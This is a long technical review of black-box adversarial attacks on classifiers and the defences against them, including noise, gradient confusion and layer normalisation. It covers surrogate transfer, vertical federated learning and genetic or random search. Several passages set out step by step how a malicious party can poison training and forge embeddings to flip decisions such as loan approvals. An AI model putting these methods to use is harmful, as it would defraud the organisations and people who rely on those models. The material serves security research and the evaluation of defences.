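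If the noise on each input number has standard deviation ν, and f is close to linear over the distances the noise covers, the noise changes each answer by about ν times the length of the gradient. The slope along a random Gaussian direction is typically about as large as that length. The noise in a symmetric estimate with step size h is therefore about ν/(√2·h) times the slope, however steep f is. With ν = 0.02 and h = 0.0001, this ratio is 141, and the attacker needs 20,000 repeated measurements to average the noise down to the size of the slope. With h = 0.01, the ratio is 1.4 and the attacker needs two.

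The measured success rates of NES, with a limit on the change to each pixel, follow the same pattern:

| Probe step h | CIFAR-10, VGG-16, no noise → ν = 0.02 | ImageNet, Inception-v3, no noise → ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% → 31% | 86% → 11% |
| 0.001 | 100% → 52% | 88% → 24% |
| 0.01 | 100% → 94% | 95% → 69% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks that used the largest of these steps succeeded almost as often, but the successful ones took 693 queries on average instead of 267. On ImageNet, the defence still stopped some attacks at that step size.

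Qin and colleagues also tested averaging. On the same CIFAR-10 network with h = 0.001, averaging 20 answers raised the success rate from 52% to 67%, but it also raised the average number of queries per success from 1,448 to 6,342. Increasing h to 0.01 without averaging worked far better and took fewer queries. On ImageNet with h = 0.01, averaging 15 answers raised the success rate from 69% to 78%. When the total number of queries is fixed, averaging can lower the success rate because it leaves fewer steps for the attack. In one such ImageNet test, averaging 10 answers lowered NES's success rate from 11% to 7.5%.

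One theoretical argument for why averaging repeated queries helps less and less is that input noise shifts the average answer wherever f is curved, and no number of repeats removes that shift. But the proof bounds the shift at each probe separately. For two nearby probes on a smooth f, the shifts are almost equal and mostly cancel when one answer is subtracted from the other, so the bound doesn't show that averaging must fail.

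With ν = 0.02, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. At this setting, the defence also hinders attackers who see only labels. HopSkipJump's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.8% to 37.7%, because the attack works close to the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the label.

### Adding noise to every output

In *Output Randomization* (2021), Park, Khan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the model's probabilities instead. They tested ZOO, the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and Bandit, a later attack that reuses gradient information from earlier steps, on 100 ImageNet pictures. With a noise variance of 0.0001, which didn't affect ordinary accuracy, NES's success rate fell from 100% to 73% and Bandit's from 92% to 58%. With a variance of 0.01, the rates fell to 2% and 7%. ZOO's success rate fell from 69%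 to zero at the highest variance, 0.0576.

The attacker in the adaptive tests could average 10, 50 or 100 answers and had twice the usual query limit, but ZOO still failed with its default optimiser. This is because ZOO used h = 0.0001. By the formula for slope noise, even the smallest of those variances (s = 0.01) then gives noise of about 71 in the slope of a probability. Reducing that to 0.1 would take 500,000 measurements, compared with 50 at h = 0.01. Park and colleagues tried larger steps on MNIST, which helped slightly against the defence but greatly weakened the attack on the undefended model. They don't report combining larger steps with averaging.

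ZOO takes logarithms of the probabilities, which magnifies errors in them. For a probability of 0.05, an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.2 in the logarithm. Park and colleagues show that the noise also biases the average of such logarithms. An attacker can reduce this bias by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

Averaging did work when Park and colleagues replaced ZOO's default optimiser with one based on Newton's method. The attack then succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 despite noise with a standard deviation of 1. They also found that ordinary ZOO runs often stopped early because the noisy loss showed no improvement. The 0% in their abstract is therefore partly due to the attack's settings.

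The noise may also reduce accuracy more than the paper's calculation suggests, because the formula for the chance of a wrong label divides by the variance of the noise instead of the standard deviation. Suppose the top class leads another by 0.5 and the defender accepts a 1% chance that noise will reverse their order. The formula then allows a variance of 0.107, which actually gives a 14% chance. The paper's measured accuracies don't depend on this formula.

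A second defence adds noise to the model's raw scores, but only during training. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified 88.1% of images correctly under PGD with the usual loss, but none when the attacker used the Carlini–Wagner loss. Very large raw scores had probably flattened the usual loss, so most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

### Misleading the attacker on purpose

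Qiu and colleagues thought normalisation stopped the attacker from approximating gradients. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) try to do this deliberately and without randomness. Their defence changes the probabilities the classifier returns, but not the classifier itself, so that the slopes an attacker measures point in a misleading direction.

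Gradient confusion hides the scores that decide the label, so the scores it returns can get worse for the attacker while the hidden ones get better. A normalised network instead returns the same scores it uses to choose the label, so lowering the target's measured shortfall brings the attack closer to success.

Let f be the true lead of the top class over the runner-up, which the attacker wants to reduce. For each query, the server does the following:

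1. It computes the true probabilities and the gradient of f with respect to the input.
2. It works out how the returned lead would have to respond to the raw scores for its gradient to point away from the true one.
3. It searches for probabilities that come as close as possible to this response. The total change across all classes should stay within a set budget, here 0.5.
4. It rescales the result to add up to 1. If the top class has changed, it swaps the two values to restore the original label.

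With 1,000 classes, step 3 is slow, so on ImageNet the server adjusts only 20 of the probabilities.

Javeri and colleagues allowed attackers 1,000 queries per picture and tested 1,000 pictures from each dataset. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 for Bandit, the only one of their four attacks that estimates gradients by finite differences:

| Defence | Limit on the perturbation's length | Limit on each pixel | Accuracy lost |
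|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 98.0% | – |
| Noise on the input | 11.6% | 41.5% | 1 point |
| Noise on the raw scores | 12.5% | 47.7% | 0.6 points |
| Random scaling of the raw scores | 4.2% | 25.1% | 0 |
| AAA, an earlier deterministic defence | 3.3% | 38.1% | 0.1 points |
| Gradient confusion | 0.9% | 28.1% | 0 |

The reductions are large, but Javeri and colleagues' explanation for them is incomplete. Their argument that the defence slows gradient estimation requires the misleading gradient to point more than 90 degrees away from the true one, but the angles they report on ImageNet range from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. At 50 degrees, a short step against the misleading gradient still achieves 64% of the best possible decrease in f, and random-direction attacks succeed even when their estimates are 89 degrees away from the true gradient.

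Something else probably contributes to the protection. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that seem to help, succeeded on 31% of the CIFAR-10 pictures after an average of only 11 queries. Without the defence, it succeeded on 99% after an average of 112. With the defence, it seems to have either succeeded almost immediately or got stuck. The server solves a new optimisation problem for every query, so the returned scores might jump between neighbouring inputs, which would disrupt small score differences much as noise does. The method also assumes that the returned and true scores respond similarly to the input because their values are close, yet the defence depends on functions with similar values having different slopes.

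The defence never changes the label, but it distorts the confidence scores. On ImageNet, the probabilities changed by a total of 0.58 on average, more than the intended 0.5 and about twice as much as under AAA. In VFL, the distortion would also affect the honest parties, who rely on these probabilities. Javeri and colleagues report about 15% extra computing time. This seems low, because computing a gradient usually takes at least as long as the prediction.

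Against a vision transformer, an adaptive version of Square Attack that averages 10 answers succeeded 24% of the time. Another adaptive version, Pendulum, which reverses direction when progress stalls, succeeded 30% of the time. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded 34% of the time with a limit on the change to each pixel, so neither adaptive version was an improvement if they used the same limit. Averaging could hardly have helped, because the defence gives the same answer every time and repeated queries only use up the query budget.

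More promising attacks on this defence remain untested. A label-only attacker gets the same answers as it would from the undefended model, so the defence gives no protection against label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, a score-based attacker could also use the 980 probabilities that the server only rescales. The ratio of any two of them is still correct, so its logarithm gives an undistorted slope for one class relative to another. This might help an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, but Javeri and colleagues tested only attacks that accept any wrong answer.

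## Can perturbations made on another model get round normalisation?

Added noise, random layers and distorted scores all interfere with what an attacker measures by querying the target. An attacker can avoid this by using a surrogate, which is another model that performs the same task. The attacker trains or downloads the surrogate, computes exact gradients on it by backpropagation, and sends the resulting perturbation to the target. The tendency of such perturbations to fool other models is called transferability.

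If normalisation protects a model by hiding its gradient, perturbations made on another model should get round it, because the attacker doesn't estimate a gradient through the normalisation layer. This is one of the two bypasses Qiu and colleagues suggest. Their paper includes a surrogate attack, but they don't report running it against the normalised model.

### Why one perturbation can fool two models

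In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained a simple linear surrogate model on the labels returned by 800 queries to the target, then altered inputs until the surrogate misclassified them. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered inputs and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

Papernot and colleagues also measured transfer between models they had trained themselves. They trained five neural networks to read handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 10,000 MNIST images. When they altered images to fool one network, at least 49% of the altered images also fooled each of the others. The changes were large, up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost ten times the common limit of 8/255.

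Neural networks resisted perturbations made on other kinds of model better than other classifiers did. The network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered images, depending on the source model, while a decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%. Part of the variation between source models comes from the size of the perturbations, since those made on the decision tree were less than a tenth as large as the rest.

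Whether a perturbation transfers depends mostly on its direction. A small perturbation δ changes the target's f by about

δ · ∇f = (length of δ) × (length of ∇f) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the target's gradient. If cos θ is 0.1, the perturbation has to be about ten times as long as one that follows the gradient exactly. Zeroth-order attacks succeed with cosines below 0.01, but they take hundreds of steps and measure the target's slope at each one, so they know which way to move. A transferred perturbation gets no such correction, so the surrogate's gradient has to be much closer to the target's.

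The gradients of two separately trained networks may agree because the networks learn similar decision boundaries. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that a surrogate learns boundaries similar to the target's, even from different training data. This doesn't explain why the boundaries are similar. The survey also cites a deeper explanation by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who argue that patterns in the data make networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

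In this account, a feature is any number computed from the input. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y times the feature is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Suppose one feature equals y, another equals 0.05y, and the attacker can shift each by 0.1. At worst, the first becomes 0.9y, which still indicates the right class, but the second becomes −0.05y, which indicates the wrong one. Both features help on ordinary inputs, so any network trained on such data may learn both, and a change that flips the second can fool every network that has learned it.

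This explanation is plausible but not settled. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says the fundamental reasons for transfer are poorly understood and cites experiments in which adversarial examples did not transfer.

### Why a chosen class is harder to hit

Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that untargeted perturbations transfer easily between large image classifiers, but targeted ones rarely produce the target label on the second model. For a targeted perturbation to work on both, the surrogate and target models must associate similar image features with the chosen class.

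Two networks may rely on different features to recognise the same class, even when their designs are almost identical. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained generator networks to make perturbations that cause classifiers to label images as snowmobiles. The generator trained against DenseNet-121 emphasised the snowmobile's blades, while the one trained against DenseNet-169 emphasised the pine trees in the background. Adding blades to an image might not fool a classifier that relies on trees. Training against several related networks helps the generator find patterns that they share.

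In VFL, choosing which class the model predicts is difficult even for an attacker who can query the target directly. With 30% of the features on CIFAR10, Qiu and colleagues' generation attack got horses classified as deer 87.23% of the time, but ships classified as horses only 0.01% of the time. An embedding designed to get dogs classified as cats sometimes produced "deer" instead.

A loan decision has only two outcomes, so any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants. The finance company in the earlier example would therefore avoid this particular problem.

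### Surrogates without batch normalisation work better

Normalisation affects transfer mainly through the surrogate. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, trained surrogates with and without batch normalisation and tested their perturbations on other ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the average attack success rate on five networks whose designs differ from the surrogate's. I-FGSM repeatedly changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. DI-FGSM also randomly resizes and pads the image to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate.

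| Surrogate | Attack | With batch normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 69.1% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-50 | DI-FGSM | 89.4% | 96.4% |
| VGG-19 | I-FGSM | 41.6% | 57.8% |
| VGG-19 | DI-FGSM | 56.8% | 66.3% |

Benz and colleagues' own averages are higher (74.2% and 90.3% for ResNet-50 with I-FGSM) because they include a target with the same design as the surrogate. Removing batch normalisation helped less with DI-FGSM, so a better attack can partly make up for a normalised surrogate's disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, removing batch normalisation from a ResNet-18 surrogate raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 71.4% to 89.6%. Galloway and colleagues had also found that perturbations made on their unnormalised VGG-11 were stronger, though the advantage was only 2.1 to 4.9 points on normalised targets.

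The reduction in transfer comes from normalising the surrogate, which the attacker chooses, and not from normalising the target, as the paper's title could suggest. Perturbations made on the unnormalised ResNet-50 succeeded 98.6% of the time on the ResNet-50 target. That target was probably normalised, since perturbations from the normalised surrogate succeeded on it exactly 100% of the time. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* also reports that VGG targets with batch normalisation were easier to fool than those without it.

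Benz and colleagues also tested layer normalisation, which Galloway and colleagues had not. It lowered accuracy under a white-box attack in all seven combinations of network and dataset, by between 2.7 and 22 percentage points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 28.0% to 17.4%. Instance and group normalisation also lowered accuracy in every case. These results make it harder to attribute the drop in accuracy to inaccurate stored averages, as Awais and colleagues did for batch normalisation, because layer normalisation doesn't store any.

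Benz and colleagues argue instead that normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features. In one experiment, they trained networks on images in which only non-robust features indicated the label. The network without batch normalisation never did better than guessing, at 10% accuracy, while the one with it began to learn after about 25 epochs. In another experiment, the robust features indicated one class and the non-robust features a different one. The normalised network first followed the robust features, with about 80% agreement, but later switched to the non-robust ones, while the unnormalised network followed the robust features throughout.

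They then explain the transfer results by saying that robust features transfer better. This seems to conflict with Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which shared non-robust features make transfer possible, but the two are compatible if a normalised network learns many fragile patterns that other networks don't use. Its perturbations, which are limited in size, would then partly target patterns that matter only to the surrogate. Training also affects the balance between shared and unshared patterns. Benz and colleagues found that a surrogate's perturbations transferred best early in training and gradually worse afterwards.

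Rougher gradients could also explain the difference. Benz and colleagues measure a network's robustness by comparing its gradient at an image with its gradient after a small random change to the image. The two gradients were less similar with batch, layer, instance or group normalisation than without normalisation. A surrogate whose gradient changes quickly from point to point gives a less reliable direction for attacking another model, whatever features the surrogate uses.

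This roughness may also make a network trained with normalisation somewhat harder to probe with large steps. But such networks were easier to fool, so this isn't a defence.

### The surrogate attack in vertical federated learning

Qiu and colleagues designed their surrogate attack for a VFL participant who never sees the model's probabilities. The attacker instead knows the labels of 1% of the training samples across all classes. For CIFAR10, that is 500 images, 50 per class. The attack has four steps:

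1. During training, add the noise pattern r to the embeddings of the known target-class samples.
2. Train a small surrogate that predicts the label from the attacker's own 16-number embedding. To stretch the few labelled samples, blend pairs of them and blend their labels in the same proportions.
3. Find a sample that the surrogate confidently puts in the target class, and add r to its embedding.
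4. Follow the surrogate's exact gradient until the loss for the target class is small enough.

The attacker then sends this embedding in place of a victim's. The attack never queries the top model, so it uses no finite differences that normalisation could spoil.

The surrogate attack was weaker than the attacks that used the real probabilities, but Qiu and colleagues call it potent when the attacker holds more than 50% of the features, or 30% on two-class tasks. They attribute its lower strength to overfitting and missing information. The surrogate's only input is the attacker's embedding, so the attacker can't use it to predict whether the honest party's evidence will outweigh that embedding.

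The existing surrogate attack is therefore a poor way to get round normalisation. On image datasets, it works well mainly above a 50% feature ratio, where the ordinary generation attack also succeeds against the normalised model. On MNIST at 30%, where normalisation cut the generation attack's success rate to 0%, the surrogate attack would probably perform poorly even without the defence. Two-class tasks at around 30% are better for testing whether the two attacks differ.

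### A good direction may still be too weak

Transfer solves the problem of a hidden gradient, but it doesn't help if the other explanation for the VFL result is right and normalisation caps the attacker's influence on the prediction.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the top model adds half the attacker's first number to the loan's approval score. The honest party contributes −3, and the model approves the loan only if the total is above zero. The attacker starts with the embedding (2, 3). Its surrogate has correctly learned that only the first number matters, so the attack raises that number and produces (8, 3).

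Without normalisation, the attacker contributes 4 and the total is 1, so the loan is approved. If a normalisation step fixes the embedding's length at 4, the embedding (8, 3) shrinks to (3.75, 1.40) and contributes only 1.87. The total is then −1.13 and the attack fails. The best possible embedding, (4, 0), would contribute 2, so the surrogate's direction achieved 94% of the possible contribution. Even a perfect surrogate would have failed, because the total would still be −1.

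If the surrogate has no normalisation, its loss may also fall mainly because the embedding is getting longer, and the target then removes that length. The attacker can fix this by putting the same normalisation step in front of the surrogate, so that the loss falls only when the direction improves. An attacker who doesn't know which step the server uses could train with several. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) uses a related method for images. It randomly varies the mean and standard deviation of the input normalisation while training a perturbation generator, so that the perturbations work on other kinds of data.

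Running the surrogate attack on Qiu and colleagues' model with and without normalisation would help to separate the two explanations. The attack should do about equally well in both cases if normalisation only hid gradients, but should weaken with normalisation if it capped influence, as the replay and scale attacks did. One version of the test should leave out the poisoning step, since normalisation may weaken poisoning too.

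### Gaining influence before attacking

An attacker who takes part in training can try to make the top model rely more on the attacker's input. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Against Vertical Federated Graph Learning*, combined this approach with a surrogate model, which they call a shadow model. Their attack, NA², targets VFL systems that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. In the main experiments, two parties have the same links but different features for each node.

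During training, the malicious party finds which features most strongly activate an important neuron in its own model. It sets at most 10% of them to their maximum value in selected training nodes, which makes the server's model depend more on that party's data. The malicious party then requests the server's probabilities once and trains the shadow model to reproduce them. It uses the shadow model to choose one link to add or remove, and sends the server the embedding that its own model computes from the altered graph.

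With a gradient-based method for choosing the link, and a standard graph network as each party's model, the success rates were:

| Dataset | Without changing the training data | With NA² |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.2% | 52.4% |
| Cora_ML | 12.6% | 67.3% |
| Citeseer | 28.5% | 86.3% |
| Pubmed | 52.5% | 89.9% |

In a separate test on Cora, changing the training data raised the success rate from 11% to 62%, while training the shadow model on the server's probabilities instead of the true labels raised it only to 14%. Doing both raised it to 65%. Training on the server's probabilities helped more when the shadow model had a different design from the attacker's own model. In one such case, it raised the success rate from 8% to 34%, while changing the training data raised it to 29% and doing both raised it to 68%.

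Chen and colleagues also scored each party's contribution by how accurately the server's model classified the training nodes using only that party's data. The correlation between the attacker's contribution and its success rate was 0.91 with two parties and 0.47 with eight. The success rate generally fell as more parties joined. Qiu and colleagues saw the opposite, but they kept the attacker's share of the features fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues split all the features among more parties.

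These results support the view that influence limits attacks in VFL, but they don't isolate its effect. Changing the training data also made the shadow model more like the server's, so the attacker gained better directions as well as more influence. The change reduced the server's accuracy on ordinary nodes too, for example from 78.3% to 74.2% on Cora, which an honest party might notice.

Noise that would ruin a finite difference did little to stop NA². When Chen and colleagues added the highest level of random noise they tried to the embeddings on Cora, the success rate of one version of the attack fell from 59.6% to 55.7%, while the server's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.8%. The attacker never subtracts two nearly equal outputs, so the noise isn't magnified. The shadow model also learns from many nodes at once, which averages out some of the error.

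The NA² paper didn't test normalisation. Normalisation would cancel any extra length that the altered features give to the attacker's embeddings, but the server's model could still learn to give those embeddings more weight. NA² also sends embeddings that the attacker's own model computes from a graph with one changed link, so it may not need unusually long embeddings. A cap on length would probably hinder NA² less than it would hinder an attack that relies on sending very large values.

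## Can a search that estimates no gradient get round normalisation?

Qiu and colleagues also suggest a second bypass, heuristic search, which needs neither a surrogate model nor a gradient estimate. The attacker proposes a change, queries the model, and keeps the change if the result improves. A defence that only spoils gradient estimates shouldn't stop such an attack. Qiu and colleagues cite the Boundary Attack, a genetic algorithm called MGAAttack, and an attack on speech recognition as examples. But the Boundary Attack has to start from an input that is already adversarial, which the VFL attacker is still looking for, and the speech attack does estimate gradients.

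### Trial and error on an embedding

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) describes the simplest kind of search, the (1+1) evolution strategy. Each round changes the current solution at random and keeps the result if it scores better. The finance company in the loan example would add a short random vector to its 16-number embedding and keep the change if ℓ, the target's shortfall, dropped.

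If both attacks take short steps of the same length, this search progresses about as fast as the generation attack. In 16 dimensions, a step along a random line achieves on average about 20% of the decrease that the best direction would, provided it goes the right way. Half the time it goes the wrong way and the attacker discards it, so the average gain is 10% per query. The generation attack moves one coordinate, which also achieves about 20% on average if the gradient favours no particular coordinate. It always moves in the right direction but needs two queries to find it, so its gain is also 10% per query.

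When the slope is small, the generation attack is already close to trial and error. The sign of its estimate depends only on which of the two queries returned the lower ℓ, and the attack scales small estimates up to about 0.1, so the size of the slope has little effect on the step. If rounding makes the two values of ℓ identical, a search that compares the same two embeddings gets no information either.

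### Why flat slopes matter less

A search that estimates no gradient can still do better where f is nearly flat, because it only needs to know whether f went down, not by how much. For any strictly increasing function φ, the search keeps the same changes whether the model returns f or φ(f).

In the two-class model from earlier, the target's raw score is 20 below the other's. The slope of the probabilities is more than 200 million times smaller than the slope of the raw scores, so a gradient attack with a fixed learning rate would hardly move if it used the probabilities. A search would make the same decisions with probabilities or raw scores, as long as the server didn't round its answers.

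With rounding, the search has to compare embeddings that are further apart. The generation attack's probe narrows the gap by 0.01, which changes ℓ too little to show up in 32-bit arithmetic. A very different embedding might narrow the gap from 20 to 16, which lowers ℓ by about 0.0000002. That is nearly four times the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so the attacker sees an improvement. If the server rounds probabilities to four decimal places, the gap has to fall below about 10 before the rounded probabilities change.

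Gradient estimators can use distant comparisons too. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (Xu, 2026) describes a method that starts with probes spread widely around the current input, which pick up a signal even far from any good solution. It narrows them as the attack proceeds to locate the best point more precisely. In targeted attacks on ImageNet images of 150,528 values each, Xu reports better overall results than other smoothing-based methods. The method computes a gradient estimate from its probes at every step, so an attacker doesn't have to stop estimating gradients to handle flat regions.

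### The Boundary Attack needs a head start

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed the Boundary Attack for attackers who see only the winning label. It begins with an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and makes it gradually more like the original:

1. Take a random step that leaves the distance to the original unchanged.
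2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.
4. Adjust the size of the random steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label. This is the share to expect when the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step.

For a targeted attack, the starting image is a real picture of the target class.

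Brendel and colleagues also provide good evidence that a search can succeed when gradients vanish. They attacked two networks trained with defensive distillation, which pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss almost disappears. A simple white-box gradient attack failed on both, but the Boundary Attack fooled them. On MNIST, its median squared perturbation was 0.0042 with distillation and 0.0036 without. On CIFAR, distillation more than doubled the squared perturbation, making the perturbation itself about 1.5 times as long, so the defence may have helped slightly there.

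If saturated probabilities were what stopped the generation attack, using labels would avoid that problem. But the Boundary Attack has to start from an input that the model already misclassifies. An image attacker can usually find one easily, and the hard part is making the change small. The VFL attacker can change the embedding by any amount, because nobody else sees it, so the whole difficulty is finding an embedding that produces the target label. Until some embedding changes the label, every query returns the same answer, and the attacker can't tell where to look next.

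### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm works on a population of candidates. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) lists MGAAttack's five steps: create a population, select candidates, combine them, randomly change (mutate) some of them, and update the population. Mutations help the search leave places where it would otherwise get stuck. In a "microbial" genetic algorithm, two candidates compete and the algorithm copies part of the winner into the loser. The outcome depends only on which candidate scored better, so flat scores are a problem only if they produce ties.

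*MGAAttack* (2020) reports very few queries per image, but it combines scores from the target with perturbations that transfer from other models, so it isn't a pure search. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) uses a related algorithm, fills the first population with adversarial examples made in a white-box setting, and describes that population as crucial to convergence. A VFL attacker's surrogate has no access to the honest party's features, so its examples would make a weaker first population. The attacker could instead start from embeddings saved for the replay attack.

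GenAttack is a better test of what a genetic search can do by itself. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) report that it needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO against Inception-v3. AutoZOOM, which does estimate gradients, needed about 157 times fewer than ZOO on the same classifier, so GenAttack's result doesn't show that avoiding gradients saved the queries. More relevant here, GenAttack also succeeded against defences that transform the input at random or in ways that have no usable gradient.

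*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that tries to make the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as a chosen two-word phrase. The attack first uses a genetic algorithm to add high-pitched noise until the transcript is within two character edits of the target. It then switches to estimating the gradient, using one-sided finite differences at 100 randomly chosen points of the recording per round. Estimating the full gradient for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries.

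The attack is therefore a poor example of how to get round a defence that spoils gradient estimates, because it relies on those estimates to get the last characters right. After 3,000 rounds, the transcripts were still 2.3 edits from the target on average, close to the point where the attack switches to gradient estimation. Taori and colleagues don't report how well the genetic stage does alone.

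Even the genetic stage depends on the size of the scores. It updates the probability of mutation after each round by

p_new = α · p_old + β / |change in the best score|

where α and β are constants. This is meant to increase mutation when the search gets stuck. On flat ground, though, the best score hardly changes from round to round, so the probability can shoot up and fill the recording with noise. If rounding leaves the best score exactly the same, the formula divides by zero. Their attack also needs DeepSpeech's scores for each character, although they describe an attacker who receives only the text.

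### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the standard random-search method for images. It changes a square patch of pixels at a random position, keeps the change if it improves the loss, and always holds the perturbation close to the maximum size allowed. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack makes large changes first and finer ones later.

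Andriushchenko and colleagues write that Square Attack "is not affected by gradient masking". This is true of defences that shrink the gradients but leave better candidates with better scores, but not of every defence that interferes with gradients. Gradient confusion, which alters the returned probabilities, stopped most Square Attack runs on CIFAR-10. Layer normalisation doesn't alter the scores in this way, so there is no similar reason to expect it to stop Square Attack.

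The squares suit image classifiers whose filters combine neighbouring pixels, but adjacent numbers in an embedding aren't related in the way neighbouring pixels are. A VFL version could replace several randomly chosen numbers at first and fewer later, rescaling each proposal to a spread of 1.

The table compares Square Attack with the three works that Qiu and colleagues cite. The Square Attack figures come from *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), which compares attacks limited to 10,000 queries per image.

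| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries | Reported result | Does it estimate the target's gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Labels and a misclassified starting image | About 1.2 million to converge on ResNet-50, far fewer for a barely visible change | Perturbations similar in size to those of white-box attacks | No |
| MGAAttack | Scores and other models to transfer from | 16 on VGG19 | Over 99.90% success on ImageNet, any wrong label | No |
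| Speech attack | Scores for each character | Up to 3,000 rounds, with about 100 queries per round in the final stage | 35% exact transcripts | Yes, in the final stage |
| Square Attack | Scores | 401 on average on ResNet-50 | 99.8% success on ImageNet | No |

These figures can't be used to rank the attacks because the tasks differ so much. DeepSpeech can produce millions of different transcripts, while an untargeted image attack succeeds with any wrong class.

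### Some label-only attacks estimate a direction

An attacker who sees only labels may still estimate gradients. HopSkipJump and QEBA, for example, estimate the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary by averaging random probe directions, each weighted by the label it produces. Flat probabilities don't affect this estimate, because a label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on.

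*Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks*, presented at ICML 2026, finds that an attack with few queries gets reliable guidance for only a small set of important pixels. Random fluctuations dominate the rest, so the attack makes changes that don't help. The paper proposes using the perturbation found so far to decide which pixels to change. Those that have already changed a lot are probably important, so the attack concentrates on them and suppresses changes elsewhere. This problem should matter much less for a VFL attacker, who has only 16 numbers to estimate and faces no penalty for unnecessary changes.

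Consensus-based optimisation does not estimate a gradient, but it is closely related to methods that do. It moves a group of candidates towards their weighted average, where a candidate with objective f gets weight e^(−αf) and α sets how strongly the weighting favours better candidates. Each candidate also moves randomly, taking larger steps the farther it is from the average.

Suppose three candidates are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with f = 3, 2 and 1. With α = 1, the weighted average is 1.58, well towards the best candidate at 2. If flat scores make every f a hundred times smaller, the average falls to 1.01, almost exactly in the middle, and the group barely shifts towards the best candidate. Raising α to 100 restores the original result. This method avoids explicit slopes but can still fail when scores are badly scaled. A search that only checks which candidate is better would make the same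 choice in both cases.

Roith and colleagues also study a variant called consensus hopping, in which all candidates jump to their average and scatter around it again. They prove that, with suitable settings and infinitely many samples, this variant and NES both approximate the gradient. The two performed similarly in their experiments. The original consensus method beat comparable algorithms in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but did worst in targeted attacks on ImageNet. Avoiding gradients therefore brought no consistent advantage, even when the attacker could query the model for full scores.

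### What still stops a search

Proposals that change only the embedding's scale, or add a constant to every number, produce ties because layer normalisation removes both changes. With 16 numbers, such proposals waste little effort. Rescaling the embedding after every change, as in the generation attack, stops later changes from having less and less effect on its direction.

A tight query budget is harder to avoid. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) puts the cost of some earlier attacks at up to $150 per image. But in VFL, 600 queries could achieve a lot. If the top model just added up evidence, an attacker who sent 600 random normalised embeddings and kept the best would typically reach about 70% of the largest possible contribution. A search that builds on its successes should do better.

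With a real top model, an embedding that works for one applicant may not work for another. The search has to compare embeddings on the same applicants, or it may keep a worse embedding because it was tested on easier ones. If each embedding were tested on ten applicants, 600 queries would cover only 60 embeddings. The best of 60 random embeddings typically reaches about 56% of the maximum.

Noise can also make the search keep the wrong embedding, especially when the two embeddings have similar scores. Suppose each answer has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.01. A change that lowers ℓ by 0.001 then looks like an improvement only 53% of the time, while one that lowers it by 0.02 does so 92% of the time. If the search remembers its best score, a single score that is too low by chance can also block real improvements for a long time. Querying the current embedding again before each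 comparison prevents this but doubles the number of queries.

Brendel and colleagues argue that label-only attacks could cope better with randomness than score-based ones, but on CIFAR-10 the random noise defence also stopped most HopSkipJump attacks, which are label-only.

No search can succeed if the most the attacker can contribute is less than the attack needs. In the earlier example where the attacker could contribute at most 0.5 and needed more than 3, every embedding fails. Where the attacker could contribute at most 4 and needed more than 1.5, even 56% of the maximum is enough. Qiu and colleagues suspect a similar limit even without normalisation. On CIFAR10, longer runs eventually stopped helping, which they attribute to the attacker having too few features.

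The replay attack is a crude search that estimates no gradient. It selects genuine embeddings by their scores, and against the normalised model it weakened along with the generation attack, which suggests that avoiding gradients isn't enough. But the replay attack scores each embedding alongside the honest party's features for the same sample, which usually support the target class too, so the search never tests whether the embedding can outweigh evidence for the source class. A search that scored candidate embeddings on source-class samples might find much stronger ones.

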